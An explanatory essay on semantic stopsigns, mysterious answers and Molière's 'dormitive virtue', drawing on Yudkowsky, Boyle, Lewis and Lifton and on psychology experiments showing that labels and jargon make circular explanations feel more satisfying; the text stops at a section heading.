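# Semantic stopsigns and mysterious answers: when words such as "emergence" and "intelligence" explain, and when they only seem to

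## What makes an answer stop an inquiry

A semantic stopsign is a word that leads a particular person to stop before asking the obvious next question. Most current discussion of the idea goes back to a series of essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, posted online in 2007. *Semantic Stopsigns* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with a child who asks where a rock came from. The adult answers that he chipped it off the boulder in the middle of the village. He says that the boulder rolled off the mountain, that the mountain is the bones of Ymir, the first giant of Norse myth, and that Ymir came from the great abyss, Ginnungagap. When the child asks where the abyss came from, the adult forbids the question.

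Each answer names a source for the thing before it. The child could check the early answers by comparing the rock with the boulder, but she has no way to check the one about the bones of Ymir. So the answers are no longer based on evidence even before someone refuses to give another.

The phrase "semantic stopsign" is older than the essay. Jonathan Wallace, who published an online magazine called the Spectacle, applied it to God. His *Morality and Truth* recalls a November 1995 issue that examined God as "a moral and semantic stopsign". A moral stopsign would keep people from bad acts. *God as a Moral Signpost*, a companion essay from that year, argues that God does this poorly because believers have invoked him for both peace and violence, and a sign that swings like a weathervane stands for nothing. A semantic stopsign keeps people from asking questions. Wallace's example in *God vs. God*,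 written in December 2001, was the sermons after the attacks of 11 September, in which preachers told mourners that God was mysterious and that it was best not to doubt his wisdom.

Yudkowsky credited Wallace and then discussed the puzzle of the First Cause. Physics traces events back to the Big Bang, and someone asks why the Big Bang happened. Answering "God" raises the question of where God came from, and replying that God has no cause solves the puzzle no better than saying "time began with the Big Bang." Yudkowsky wondered how anyone could fail to notice this. Part of his answer was that saying "God" marks a person as belonging to a group, which gives people a motive to say it whether or not it helps solve the puzzle.

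Yudkowsky's other examples are political. An acquaintance answered "liberal democracy" to every hard question about future technology, such as how far a government should supervise parents who choose their children's genes. Yudkowsky imagined that if someone had proposed leaving the matter to the Coca-Cola corporation instead, the acquaintance would have asked what the company would do and how well it had handled similar problems. Several commenters thought the example unfair, since democracy has arguably done better than anything else people have tried. But a person can stop at a good answer as easily as at a bad one, and the acquaintance took offence at the question when he could have made that defence himself.

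Yudkowsky cautioned that "no word is a stopsign of itself". The term describes a word's effect on a person, and he warned readers against using it as an all-purpose rebuttal to things they dislike. He reported that "intelligence" had once stopped him but no longer did. A critic who calls a word a stopsign therefore needs to identify someone who stopped there and the question that person missed. One commenter wanted to count only a refusal to consider the next question, arguing that nobody lives long enough to ask them all. That criterion would cover the adult and his abyss but miss the person to whom the next question never occurs, which is probably the more likely failure when the word is a respectable scientific one.

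### Mysterious answers

Whether an answer acts as a stopsign depends on the thinker. Yudkowsky's *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* (2007) describes the kind of hypothesis that tends to produce one. Its main example is vital force, or *élan vital*, which some earlier scientists thought distinguished living matter from dead matter. The essay lists four signs of a mysterious answer. It satisfies curiosity without shaping what people expect to observe. It has no moving parts, only a uniform substance or force that is present or absent. Those who offer it are proud that ordinary science can't explain the phenomenon. Finally, the phenomenon remains as wonderfully inexplicable as it was before the answer was given.

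These signs concern partly the hypothesis and partly the people who hold it. Anyone can check for moving parts by looking at the hypothesis alone. Pride in ignorance is a trait only of the person, who may still hold a sound theory. The sign about curiosity involves both, because the hypothesis fails to guide expectation and the person feels satisfied with it.

The persistence of the mystery is harder to classify as a sign about the hypothesis or about its holder. Yudkowsky argued in the same essay that no phenomenon is mysterious in itself, because ignorance is a state of the person. On that view, the sign has to concern what the hypothesis does for its holder, who understands no more after accepting it completely than before. It helps to reserve "mysterious answer" for a hypothesis that fits every outcome equally well and leaves the phenomenon as puzzling as it was, and to treat pride and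 premature satisfaction as evidence about the holder.

### The same point in probabilities

Yudkowsky tested vital force as an explanation by asking whether a moving hand gives off heat or absorbs it. Someone who knows only that vital force moves the hand cannot say, unless they have already felt a moving hand. He called such an explanation "a disguised hypothesis of maximum entropy". A hypothesis has maximum entropy when it gives every possible outcome the same probability.

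Suppose a working muscle could warm, cool or stay at the same temperature. "Vital force" gives no reason to expect one outcome over another, so each gets a one-in-three chance. A chemical model in which the muscle burns fuel makes warming much more likely than the other two.

| Outcome | Vital force | Chemical model | Likelihood ratio (chemical to vital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warms | 0.333 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
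| Cools | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Stays the same | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable one hypothesis makes an observation than another does. If the muscle warms, the ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.333, or 2.7 to 1 in favour of the chemical model. By Bayes' rule, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so someone who began at even odds should now give the chemical model a probability of about 73 per cent. If the muscle had cooled, the ratio would have been nearly 7 to 1 in favour of vital force. The chemical model gains when the muscle warms because it assigns less probability to other outcomes, such as cooling, which would count against it. Its uncertainty about the outcome, measured as entropy, is about 0.57 bits, against 1.58 bits for vital force.

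Vital force and a plain "I don't know" both give each outcome one chance in three, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 whatever the muscle does. No result of this experiment could favour vital force over an admission of ignorance.

Repeating the experiment does not simply multiply the ratio by 2.7 again. A believer in vital force who has watched one muscle warm will learn from it to expect the next to warm too. The ratio grows further only with new questions. Three new questions with the same probabilities, all answered as the chemical model predicts, would put the ratio near 20 to 1.

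The weak point of the exercise is that it gives each outcome a probability of one third. People seldom state probabilities when they use a word, and a critic who assigns equal chances on an opponent's behalf has already partly assumed the conclusion. It is fairer to find out what the people who used the word expected before the results came in, and what would have surprised them.

### Three tests

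That gives the first of three tests for any suspect word, which is to ask what it ruled out. A word may rule out very little and still rule out something. When a reader objected that evidence had counted against vital force, someone replying under the essay agreed and added that every such doctrine forbids at least one experience, the discovery of an ordinary explanation. This prohibition is real but weak, because an experimenter can't use it to decide where to look.

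A second test is whether the word came with parts that people could reason about. A description of a mechanism gives its parts, what they do and how they are organized, in enough detail for someone to work out what happens if one part changes. The chemical model of muscle includes fuel and oxygen, so a physiologist can ask what would happen if the oxygen were cut off. A force that is only present or absent has no parts to ask about in this way. The two tests can give different results, because a bare regularity ("muscles warm when they work") rules out a good deal but has no parts.

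The remaining test is whether inquiry continued after people accepted the word. We can check this by looking at the historical record for the experiments they then ran or failed to run. The worry that a word can block inquiry is much older than Yudkowsky's essays. In 1898, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce stated a "first rule of logic", whose famous corollary is "do not block the way of inquiry". Pelkey notes in *Emptiness and desire in the first rule of logic* that readers often confuse the two.

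A placeholder term names an unknown cause or mechanism that later work may or may not fill in. It may rule out almost nothing and specify no mechanism, yet still lead people to look for what it names. "Evolution" and "the Big Bang" stand for theories that make many predictions, but as one commenter on *Semantic Stopsigns* pointed out, a person can use either term to end a conversation.

### Every explanation stops somewhere

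If a stopsign is wherever questions stop, every explanation seems to end in one, since nobody can answer "why?" for ever. Yudkowsky's *Explain/Worship/Ignore?* (2007) discusses this problem through a tribesman who asks why water falls from the sky. The wise man tells him that it is the blood of battling sky spirits and, when asked where the spirits come from, whispers, "From the long long ago." A reply under the essay usefully distinguishes these answers. Blood from creatures in the sky was once a reasonable hypothesis that turned out to be false, whereas it is not clear how anyone would test "the long long ago".

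Yudkowsky compared the tribesman's position to a computer's dialog box with three buttons. The tribesman can look for an explanation, leave the matter alone, or enjoy the mystery, which Yudkowsky labelled Worship. Each explanation brings the box back, because chemistry explains life, atoms explain chemistry, and so on down to quarks and back to the Big Bang. Yudkowsky wrote that the chain must reach an explanation that needs no explanation, and that perhaps this is the only one worth knowing, then remarked that he had just pressed Worship. When a reader asked why the chain could not go on for ever, he replied that his "must" was ironic, and that an infinite regress would itself make him curious about why this regress exists and not some other.

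He answers the objection by saying that stopping is fine as long as the person recognizes that the next question is open. Someone who finds the origin of the universe paradoxical and wonders how the paradox resolves is still explaining, however long the answer takes. Someone who puts the question off until tomorrow has ignored it, but can know that they have. The adult in the village instead declared the question off limits.

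Some commenters went further and defended certain stops. One considered "abiogenesis", the origin of life from non-living matter, a necessary stop sign because, like a note on the unexplored part of a map, it marks where explanation by descent from earlier life runs out and a different kind of explanation has to take over. Another observed, under the later essay, that some questions in computer science have mundane answers that no realistic computer could ever reach. Both stops come with a reason that other people can examine. So does the theist's claim that the chain ends with God because God exists necessarily. The obvious next question is why God's existence is necessary, and others can check whether the theist has an argument for it.

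The criterion can be hard to apply, because a textbook that ends its account of how life began at "abiogenesis" reads the same whether its author thinks the question is open or closed. An outsider can usually tell which only from what the author or the field did afterwards.

### Language models in brief

Several of the disputed words come from research on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model reads and produces text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them or more. In the first and longest stage of training, a computer runs the model over a very large collection of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually follows, and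 adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, is the average over many tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right one. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of one third gives about 1.10, so a model that spreads its probability evenly scores worse than one that favours the right token, as vital force did above. Researchers have found that loss falls along smooth curves, called scaling laws, as they increase the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of computation. These curves forecast the loss, but they are not enough to predict which tasks a model with that loss will be able to perform. After this first stage, developers train the model further on sample answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable results,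 so a present-day chatbot's behaviour comes only partly from next-token prediction on collected text.

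## Opium's "dormitive virtue" and related kinds of empty answer

The best-known empty explanation comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Argan is a hypochondriac whose brother suggests that he become a doctor and so have everything he needs at hand. Argan objects that he doesn't know the diseases or speak Latin well enough, but his brother assures him that this will all come with the cap and gown. In the mock examination that follows, conducted in a jumble of Latin and French, an examiner asks why opium makes people sleep. The candidate replies that there is a dormitive virtue in it, a sleep-inducing power whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. A chorus of doctors sings that he has answered very well and deserves to join their learned body.

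Another examiner asks why doctors prescribe rhubarb and senna to purge bile, and the candidate answers that both have a purgative power. For dropsy, asthma, toothache and everything else, he prescribes an enema, then bleeding, then a purge. If the illness persists, he repeats all three. He then swears to follow the old opinions, good or bad, and to use only the faculty's remedies, even if the patient dies.

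### The quarrel over qualities

In *Dormitive virtues, scholastic qualities, and the new philosophies*, Keith Hutchison connects the lines with the doctrine of qualities held by the scholastics, the medieval university teachers who built on Aristotle. As its critics described it, the doctrine held that a body acts as it does because it has a real quality, such as heat or whiteness, distinct from the arrangement of its matter.

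Calling a quality "occult" at the time usually meant only that people could not perceive it directly. Opium's power over sleep fits that description, since people know it only by its effects. Hutchison's *What Happened to Occult Qualities in the Scientific Revolution?* explains that Christian Aristotelians tended to deny that occult qualities existed. When they did accept one, they held that nobody could understand it, because knowledge in their tradition covered only what the senses can reach, and this gave people a reason to stop asking about it.

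Jokes about such powers were popular in the seventeenth century, according to *La vertu dormitive de l'opium* (2012). The French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal made fun of the "opening virtue" of a key and the "attracting virtue" of a hook. The key is a good example because anyone who takes a lock apart can see how the key's shape moves the bolt, without any further power. Pascal's joke works against powers that people can describe only by their results, and he did not reject causal powers altogether.

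The chemist Robert Boyle made this complaint seriously in *The origine of formes and qualities* (1666), where he imagined asking the scholastics why snow dazzles the eyes. They answer that it has a quality of whiteness. Asked what whiteness is, they call it a real entity that makes the matter it joins white. Asked why white things dazzle more than green or blue ones, they may say that this is the nature of white things. Boyle himself answered that white bodies reflect more of the light falling on them towards the eye. He thought that accepting the scholastic answers made further research seem needless or hopeless.

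Boyle offers little evidence for this claim about what happened to inquiry. He was promoting a rival theory, which explained qualities by the size, shape and motion of particles, and his preface names nobody who gave up an investigation because of the word "quality". A related term, "substantial form", meaning roughly what makes a body the kind of thing it is, became notorious for obscurity in the same period. Robert Pasnau, a historian of philosophy, writes that no one has satisfactorily answered whether thinkers rejected such forms for good reasons. In a letter of 1686, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Boyle*, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accepted the scholastics' general account of bodies and objected only to citing a form or quality to explain a particular phenomenon, which he thought was "saying nothing".

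### The charge of circularity

The usual objection to the candidate's answer has three premises:

1. An explanation must cite something other than the fact it explains.
2. "Opium has a dormitive virtue" means only that opium reliably makes people sleep.
3. The examiner asked why opium reliably makes people sleep.

The candidate has therefore only repeated the fact he had to explain. Elanor Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* collects early versions of this objection. In 1665 the English writer Joseph Glanvill criticized the claim that fire burns because of its heat, calling it "an empty dry return to the Question". John Locke remarked in 1689 that explaining digestion by a digestive faculty amounts to saying that digestion is done by something able to digest.

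A defender can reject the second premise and say that the virtue is a distinct thing in the opium that produces the sleep. The answer is then no longer circular, but the defender has to say what this thing is, and has no evidence for it except the sleep. Taylor pairs the two objections because the answer is either circular or mysterious. Another of her sources, the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, complained that philosophers gave fire a separate faculty for everything it does, including hardening some bodies and softening others. If someone adds a faculty after each new effect, no effect can count against the theory.

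### What the answer rules out

The second premise is still the weakest, because the pattern could exist without the virtue. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the American philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and that this information may be very slight or even negative. In his example, someone asks why a CIA man was there when a dignitary dropped dead, and is told that it was a coincidence. That answer explains something, because it rules out a plot.

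Lewis then considered a patient who takes opium and falls asleep, and a doctor who explains this by citing opium's dormitive virtue. Suppose opium is inert and the merchants know it. Whenever they see a patient take it, they sneak in and give the patient a real sleeping drug. Everyone who takes opium therefore falls asleep, although opium has no power to cause sleep. The doctor's answer implies that this story is false and that the cause somehow involves the opium's own properties.

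However, Lewis changed the question. His doctor explains why one patient fell asleep after taking opium, whereas Molière's examiner asks why opium makes people sleep, which already assumes that the merchants aren't responsible. Taylor makes a similar distinction. Philosophers mostly object to the general explanation, and more readily accept that Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because only Laura took something with a dormitive virtue.

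Even as a reply to the examiner, "dormitive virtue" has some content, because it places the cause of sleep in the opium itself. Opium might instead make people sleep only because they expect it to, and then the cause would be their belief and the ritual of taking medicine. A doctor could test this by giving some patients opium and others an inert pill that looks and tastes the same, without telling them which they had. The patients who took opium should sleep more if the power is in the drug, and the two groups should sleep about equally if expectation is the only cause. "Dormitive virtue" is therefore more informative than "vital force" was in the muscle example.

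Boyle discussed the similar case of some chemists who held that all solidity comes from salt. He objected that they had named the ingredient in which solidity resides without showing how it arises. He also had evidence against them, because water freezes solid in a sealed glass vessel that salt can't enter. An answer that only locates a cause can therefore turn out to be false, unlike an empty one.

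Philosophers call a power of this kind a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when someone drops it. Stephen Mumford, a British philosopher who defended the explanatory value of dispositions, argued that we use words for them where we can't fully explain why a thing behaves as it does. He also held that a disposition and its physical basis are the same property described in two ways. On this view, "dormitive virtue" identifies by its effect the same property that a chemist may later describe by its structure. The term is therefore a placeholder, and using it is honest if the speaker admits that the explanation is incomplete.

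A doctor could not learn from the candidate's answer which ingredient matters, how much to give, how long the sleep will last or how to wake the patient. Taylor quotes a modern answer from the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick, who explains that opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which are similar in structure to peptides the body makes, and that these alkaloids bind to opiate receptors in the brain.

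This account has parts that we can reason about. Opium without its morphine should lose much of its effect. A different molecule that activates the same receptors should make a patient drowsy without opium. A drug that blocks the receptors should wake the patient, and doctors use naloxone this way to treat overdoses. The name "opiate receptor" also comes from what the receptor responds to, but pharmacologists can measure how tightly a substance binds to it in a test tube, without observing whether the substance makes anyone sleepy. This gives them the independent evidence that the dormitive virtue lacked. McKitrick's sentence doesn't explain how binding leads to sleep. Part of the answer is that opioids make many nerve cells less likely to fire.

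Some people still looked for the source of opium's sleep-inducing power. When the German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine in the early nineteenth century, he first called it the *principium somniferum*, or sleep-making principle. That term means almost the same as the candidate's "dormitive virtue", but Sertürner used it for a substance that he could separate from the rest of the opium and test.

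Some philosophers go further than Lewis and hold that explanations properly end with powers. Taylor's example comes from Alexander Bird, who explains why there is no ten-ton sphere of uranium by uranium's disposition to explode before it reaches that mass. Physicists can explain more, since splitting uranium nuclei release neutrons that split others. The charge of an electron is a better example for Bird's side because nobody has found that electrons have parts. Opium's power was never a good place to stop explaining, since people could already separate opium into its parts.

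Taylor does not say whether the candidate's answer is good. She argues that an explanation has to report something that the fact really depends on and that suits the people asking. A clinic usually wants a mechanism because it shows where to intervene. She compares Molière's joke with one from the television comedy *Police Squad*, in which a detective asks where a rock thrown through a window came from and a forensic scientist tells him how the molten Earth cooled and formed a crust. The scientist's answer explains where rocks come from, but it doesn't help the detective find out who threw this one.

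### Empty content, social pressure and private satisfaction

The doctors' applause is a separate problem from the candidate's answer. They could have applauded a good explanation too, and the oath would still have discouraged him from questioning it. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described this kind of pressure in a much harsher setting, the "thought reform" that Chinese Communists carried out in prisons and revolutionary universities. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he used the term "thought-terminating cliché" for a short, definitive-sounding phrase that is easily memorized and becomes "the start and finish of any ideological analysis". One of his examples is "bourgeois mentality", which was used to dismiss a person's wish to express himself, explore other ideas or reach a balanced political judgement.

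Such a phrase may be meaningful and even true of the person. It ends the discussion because the group treats anyone who continues as disloyal, which in thought reform could lead to public humiliation or worse. Lifton added that every group uses some such language, partly to show who belongs.

Wikipedia's *Thought-terminating cliché* gives "semantic stop-sign" as another name for the same concept, but Lifton's own observations count against equating the two. He described people who dutifully repeated the expected clichés in public but looked for more meaningful ways to express themselves in private. They still had questions after the conversation ended, so the clichés were not semantic stopsigns for them. Yudkowsky's acquaintance, who answered "liberal democracy" to every hard question, stopped questioning although nobody was pressing him to. Repeating a cliché can, however, turn it into a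 stopsign. Lifton thought that constant use of such language narrows what a person can think and feel, and one of his subjects said that after using the same pattern of words for so long "you feel chained".

Two other terms describe similar faults. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner used "explanatory fictions" for inner causes that people infer from behaviour and then use to explain it. If the only evidence of a woman's musical ability is that she plays the piano well, her ability can't explain her playing. This is the dormitive virtue applied to people, and Skinner's remedy was to look for causes in a person's history and surroundings. Yudkowsky's "applause lights" are statements that invite approval but propose nothing, such as a speaker's call to balance the risks and opportunities of a new technology. He suggested testing such a statement by reversing it. Nobody would argue against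 balancing risks and opportunities, so the original statement probably tells the audience nothing new.

| Kind | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dormitive virtue | "Opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power" | Look for parts, and for evidence of the power apart from its effect |
| Thought-terminating cliché | "Bourgeois mentality", as a reply to someone who wants a balanced judgement | Make it safe to keep asking, or ask outside the group |
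| Semantic stopsign | "Liberal democracy", as an answer to every question about future technology | Put the next question to the person who stopped |
| Explanatory fiction | "She plays well because she has musical ability" | Find out what changes the behaviour, such as lessons and practice |
| Applause light | "We must balance the risks and opportunities" | Reverse the sentence, then ask for a proposal that someone could oppose |

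A single phrase can have the first three faults in the table, together or separately. Suppose officials in a licensing office take bribes, and people explain it as "human nature". A researcher writes this in her notes as a first hypothesis. If all she means is that people tend to take bribes, her explanation is a dormitive virtue, because it identifies the tendency only by the behaviour she wants to explain. But she has not stopped investigating, and next week she will compare this office with one across town where nobody takes bribes.

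The manager uses the same words when a clerk asks about the bribes at a staff meeting, and everyone understands that she should drop the subject. She does, but she goes home still wondering who gets the money. Used this way, the phrase is a thought-terminating cliché. It is a semantic stopsign for a new recruit who hears it over lunch from a colleague who would happily have discussed the matter further. He thinks it settles the question and never thinks to ask why the other office is honest.

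The phrase isn't always empty either. An economist might use it to mean that officials in any office will take bribes when the sums are large and nobody checks. That claim rules out the idea that this office simply hired unusually dishonest people, and it predicts that bribery will fall if someone starts checking.

Each person needs a different remedy. The researcher needs a mechanism, and the recruit may need only to hear about the office across town. The clerk already knows that the manager's answer explains nothing, so a lecture on circular explanations would not help her. She needs a safe way to report the bribes to someone outside the office.

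## Experiments on why labels feel like explanations

Psychologists have tested whether people prefer an explanation when it contains a word that adds no information. They often do, typically by half a point to a point on a seven-point scale. Most of the experiments measure how satisfied people feel, not whether they stop asking questions.

### An invented name for odd behaviour

*The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) applied the question raised by Molière's opium to human behaviour. The researchers recruited 160 American adults online and gave each one of four short stories. In one, a man called Randy takes an expensive painting from his office because a co-worker jokingly told him to. Half the participants read that Randy has a tendency to imitate other people and obey commands. The other half read that he has "Depathapy", followed by the same description.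 The researchers had made up the name and used it for different symptoms in each story, so participants could not have known anything about it.

Participants rated the explanation 4.40 out of 7 on average with the name and 3.40 without it, a gap of about half a standard deviation. When the tendency had a name, they also blamed the person less, thought the tendency more likely to be biological, and were more confident that other people with it would behave the same way.

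Two further experiments, each with 160 new participants, changed the wording to find out why the name helped.

| What participants read | With "Depathapy" | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| "a tendency to..." | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| "a condition that is defined by a tendency to..." | 4.39 | 3.58 |
| "a condition that causes a tendency to..." | 4.08 | probably about 4.3 |

Saying "condition" outright did not remove the name's advantage, though it should have if people liked the name only because it suggested a recognized condition. The advantage disappeared only when both versions said that the condition *causes* the tendency. Giffin and colleagues concluded that people take a name as a sign that some underlying cause exists. The paper gives the last figure in the table as 3.74, but this is probably a misprint, because two of the paper's statistical tests make sense only if the figure was about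 4.3. If 3.74 were correct, the case for their conclusion would be much weaker.

"A condition that causes a tendency to imitate others" is hardly more informative than "Depathapy". It identifies the condition only by its effect, as the candidate did with opium.

Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the first experiment with 314 Russians, most of them students. The name helped again, though less, with averages of 4.97 with it and 4.32 without it. But participants who saw the name were no more likely to think that people with the tendency share a common cause, which counts against the American team's conclusion. The question was strict, asking about a cause shared by "all and only" the people with the tendency. Someone could easily believe that something made Randy take the painting without believing that the same thing affects everyone like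 him.

In a second Russian experiment, 133 people rated the explanations from memory a week after reading the story. By then the explanation with the name was no more satisfying than the one without it (4.91 against 4.83). Other effects lasted, and people who had seen the name were still much more confident that others with the tendency would act the same way. They had often forgotten "Depathapy" and wrote "disease" or "kleptomania" instead. Aslanov and colleagues therefore suggest that the name leads people to classify the behaviour as an illness and then apply what they already believe about illnesses.

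### Labels that a community uses

People often say things like "I can't sleep because I have insomnia". In *Explaining without Information*, the cognitive scientists Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman tested whether such explanations seem better when the label is "entrenched", meaning commonly used in a community. In four experiments, people rated explanations lower when the label was not entrenched, even if the label merely named what it was meant to explain. In the two experiments where groups of experts had coined the new labels, most participants could not report that entrenchment had affected their judgement.

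A follow-up paper, *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* (Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman, 2020), used medical diagnoses. In one story, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and one of them answers, "Because he has perreptophobia." Some participants read that mental health experts had accepted this name. Others read that the two colleagues had found no record of the symptoms and had made up the name. Both versions added that nothing else was known about perreptophobia. Among the 361 participants, those who read that the name was established thought it answered the question better than those who read that it was made up.

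In an experiment with another 360 people, some stories said the symptoms occurred together by accident, with no common cause. Participants still preferred the established label, and its common use made them more inclined to believe in a common cause even though they had acknowledged there was none. Mental health professionals generally rated uninformative labels poorly but also preferred the established ones. The evidence for this preference among professionals is weaker. A gap this large would turn up about four times in a hundred even if the label's status made no difference to them, and the preference vanished when the order of the stories drew attention to what the researchers were varying.

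In *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, Molnar and Sloman found in four experiments that American partisans thought a circular explanation was more informative when they believed a particular political community used the explanation's label, so the community doesn't have to consist of experts.

### Irrelevant neuroscience and other jargon

The best-known experiments in this area added neuroscience to explanations that did not need it. Deena Weisberg and her colleagues published them in 2008, and *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. One of the 18 items concerned the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point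 of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans link the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This adds nothing to either explanation, because it leaves out how those circuits produce the error.

Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students, but not among experts. The experts thought it made good explanations worse.

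Later results are mixed. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants found a small but reliable effect on laypeople. Väth and colleagues used the curse of knowledge item in lectures at the University of Göttingen between 2008 and 2022, where 887 students each rated one version on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's, from −0.04 to 0.07. Their online study of 430 people used all 18 items. In that study, neuroscience raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise, but it didn't raise ratings of bad explanations significantly more than those of good ones. The evidence is weaker for a related claim, that pictures of brains make a scientific argument more persuasive, and *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists several failures to replicate it.

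*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants that help explain when jargon makes an explanation more satisfying. One question was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The circular answer was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." Another version added that charged leptons collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. Across three topics, adding jargon of this kind raised satisfaction with circular answers from about 2.8 to 3.5 out of 7. Adding it to answers that described each step from cause to effect did not raise satisfaction, and replacing plain words in those answers with jargon lowered it.

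Participants also rated how many gaps each explanation had. They noticed the gaps in plain circular answers but saw fewer when the answer contained jargon, apparently because they assumed that the technical words supplied the missing steps. Jargon made circular answers more satisfying even when the researchers had invented it, as when they replaced "hydrolysis" with "dryholysis" in an item about food waste.

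### What people take a label to mean

These studies suggest that a label might feel like an explanation partly because people take it as a sign that experts know more than the speaker has said. The perreptophobia experiments support this, because the two versions of the story differed only in who used the name. But this can't be the whole reason. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made the source of both circular and complete explanations seem more expert, but made only the circular ones more satisfying. And "Depathapy" worked even though people who read it were not significantly more likely to think experts recognized the disorder.

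People may also take a name to mean that the cases form a real category. Ahn, Taylor and colleagues found that when a category seems real, people readily believe its members share an underlying essence that causes their visible features. They believe this less when the grouping seems arbitrary. In one item, some participants read about a mental disorder called BLV with three official symptoms, while others read that about 500 people on Earth just happen to have all three. The first group thought it more likely that the symptoms had a single cause. However, they had also read that BLV was a disorder with official criteria, so the name may explain only part of the effect.

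People might believe that a cause exists because they assume the label is an expert term or because they assume it names a real category, since they usually expect both to have a cause. Most of the evidence fits the idea that people use a label to fill a gap in an explanation, and that the kind of cause they assume depends on the subject. They may assume that odd behaviour comes from an illness, and that sparks from candy come from a physical process that a physicist could describe.

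### Overrating one's own understanding

People also overrate their understanding when nobody has given them a label. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

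One possible reason, discussed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who closes a zipper every morning may feel they understand it until they have to explain what the slider does to the teeth.

Asking for an explanation also weakens the effect of jargon. When Cruz and Lombrozo asked people a follow-up question after they read a circular answer, the advantage of the jargon version shrank by about 0.4 points. In another experiment, participants wrote their own explanations, and their satisfaction with the original jargon fell by a similar amount. So a listener can undo part of the effect by asking "how does that work?", even without knowing the subject.

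### From feeling satisfied to stopping

An answer is a semantic stopsign only if people stop asking questions after hearing it, and satisfaction ratings can't show whether they do. Cruz and Lombrozo did ask participants whether they would want an expert's advice before deciding if an explanation was true, and jargon made them want it more. This was only a stated wish, but it suggests that people can find an answer more satisfying and still be more willing to look further. A better test would let participants either read more about the subject or move on, and compare how many read more after answers with and without a label.

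*The seductions of clarity* (2021), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, argues that people use the feeling of clarity to decide when to stop thinking about a matter. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a quick way to judge that they have thought enough. They keep going when they feel confused and move on when the matter feels clear. This habit is sensible because the feeling of clarity often comes with real understanding. But people can also feel clarity without understanding, and anyone who can produce that feeling in them can get them to stop before they notice what is wrong.

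To see how someone might do this, Nguyen looked at how real understanding lets people classify new cases, see how facts are connected, produce explanations and pass them on. A manipulator therefore offers a system of ideas that makes all of this feel easy. He has an advantage over an honest teacher, because his system can be false as long as it holds up until people stop checking. Nguyen called this seduction, as opposed to intimidation, which makes people afraid to think otherwise. The pressure behind Lifton's clichés was mostly intimidation.

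One of Nguyen's examples is the conspiracy theory, which lets believers immediately explain any disagreement as the work of a hidden enemy. A filmmaker who believes the Earth is flat told CNN that the universe now felt "more manageable". His other example is institutions' use of numbers. The Human Development Index gives each country a single score for its quality of life, and a reader may accept the ranking without asking what went into it. The people who design such measures usually have good reasons for them, so Nguyen's argument doesn't require anyone to intend the harm. He also doesn't think people who stop inquiring too early are simply lazy or gullible.

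Nguyen called his proposal a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. He drew some support from studies in which people more readily believed statements that were easy to read or already familiar. The jargon experiments fit his proposal less well. Replacing plain words with jargon made circular answers more satisfying but harder to understand, so the satisfaction can't have come from their being easy to understand. The "depathapy" experiment fits better, because people who read the name felt more able to predict how others with the condition would behave.

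Language models could trigger the same feelings without anyone planning it. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that models may learn from their training data which cues readers like, and so use jargon by default. They also cite a study in which people felt they understood something better just because they expected an algorithm to be able to explain it. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises the related worry that people who can easily get an answer from an AI will count it as something they already know. These ideas about chatbots are conjectures, since people in the nine jargon experiments rated explanations written by the researchers or by other participants.

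### When trusting a label is reasonable

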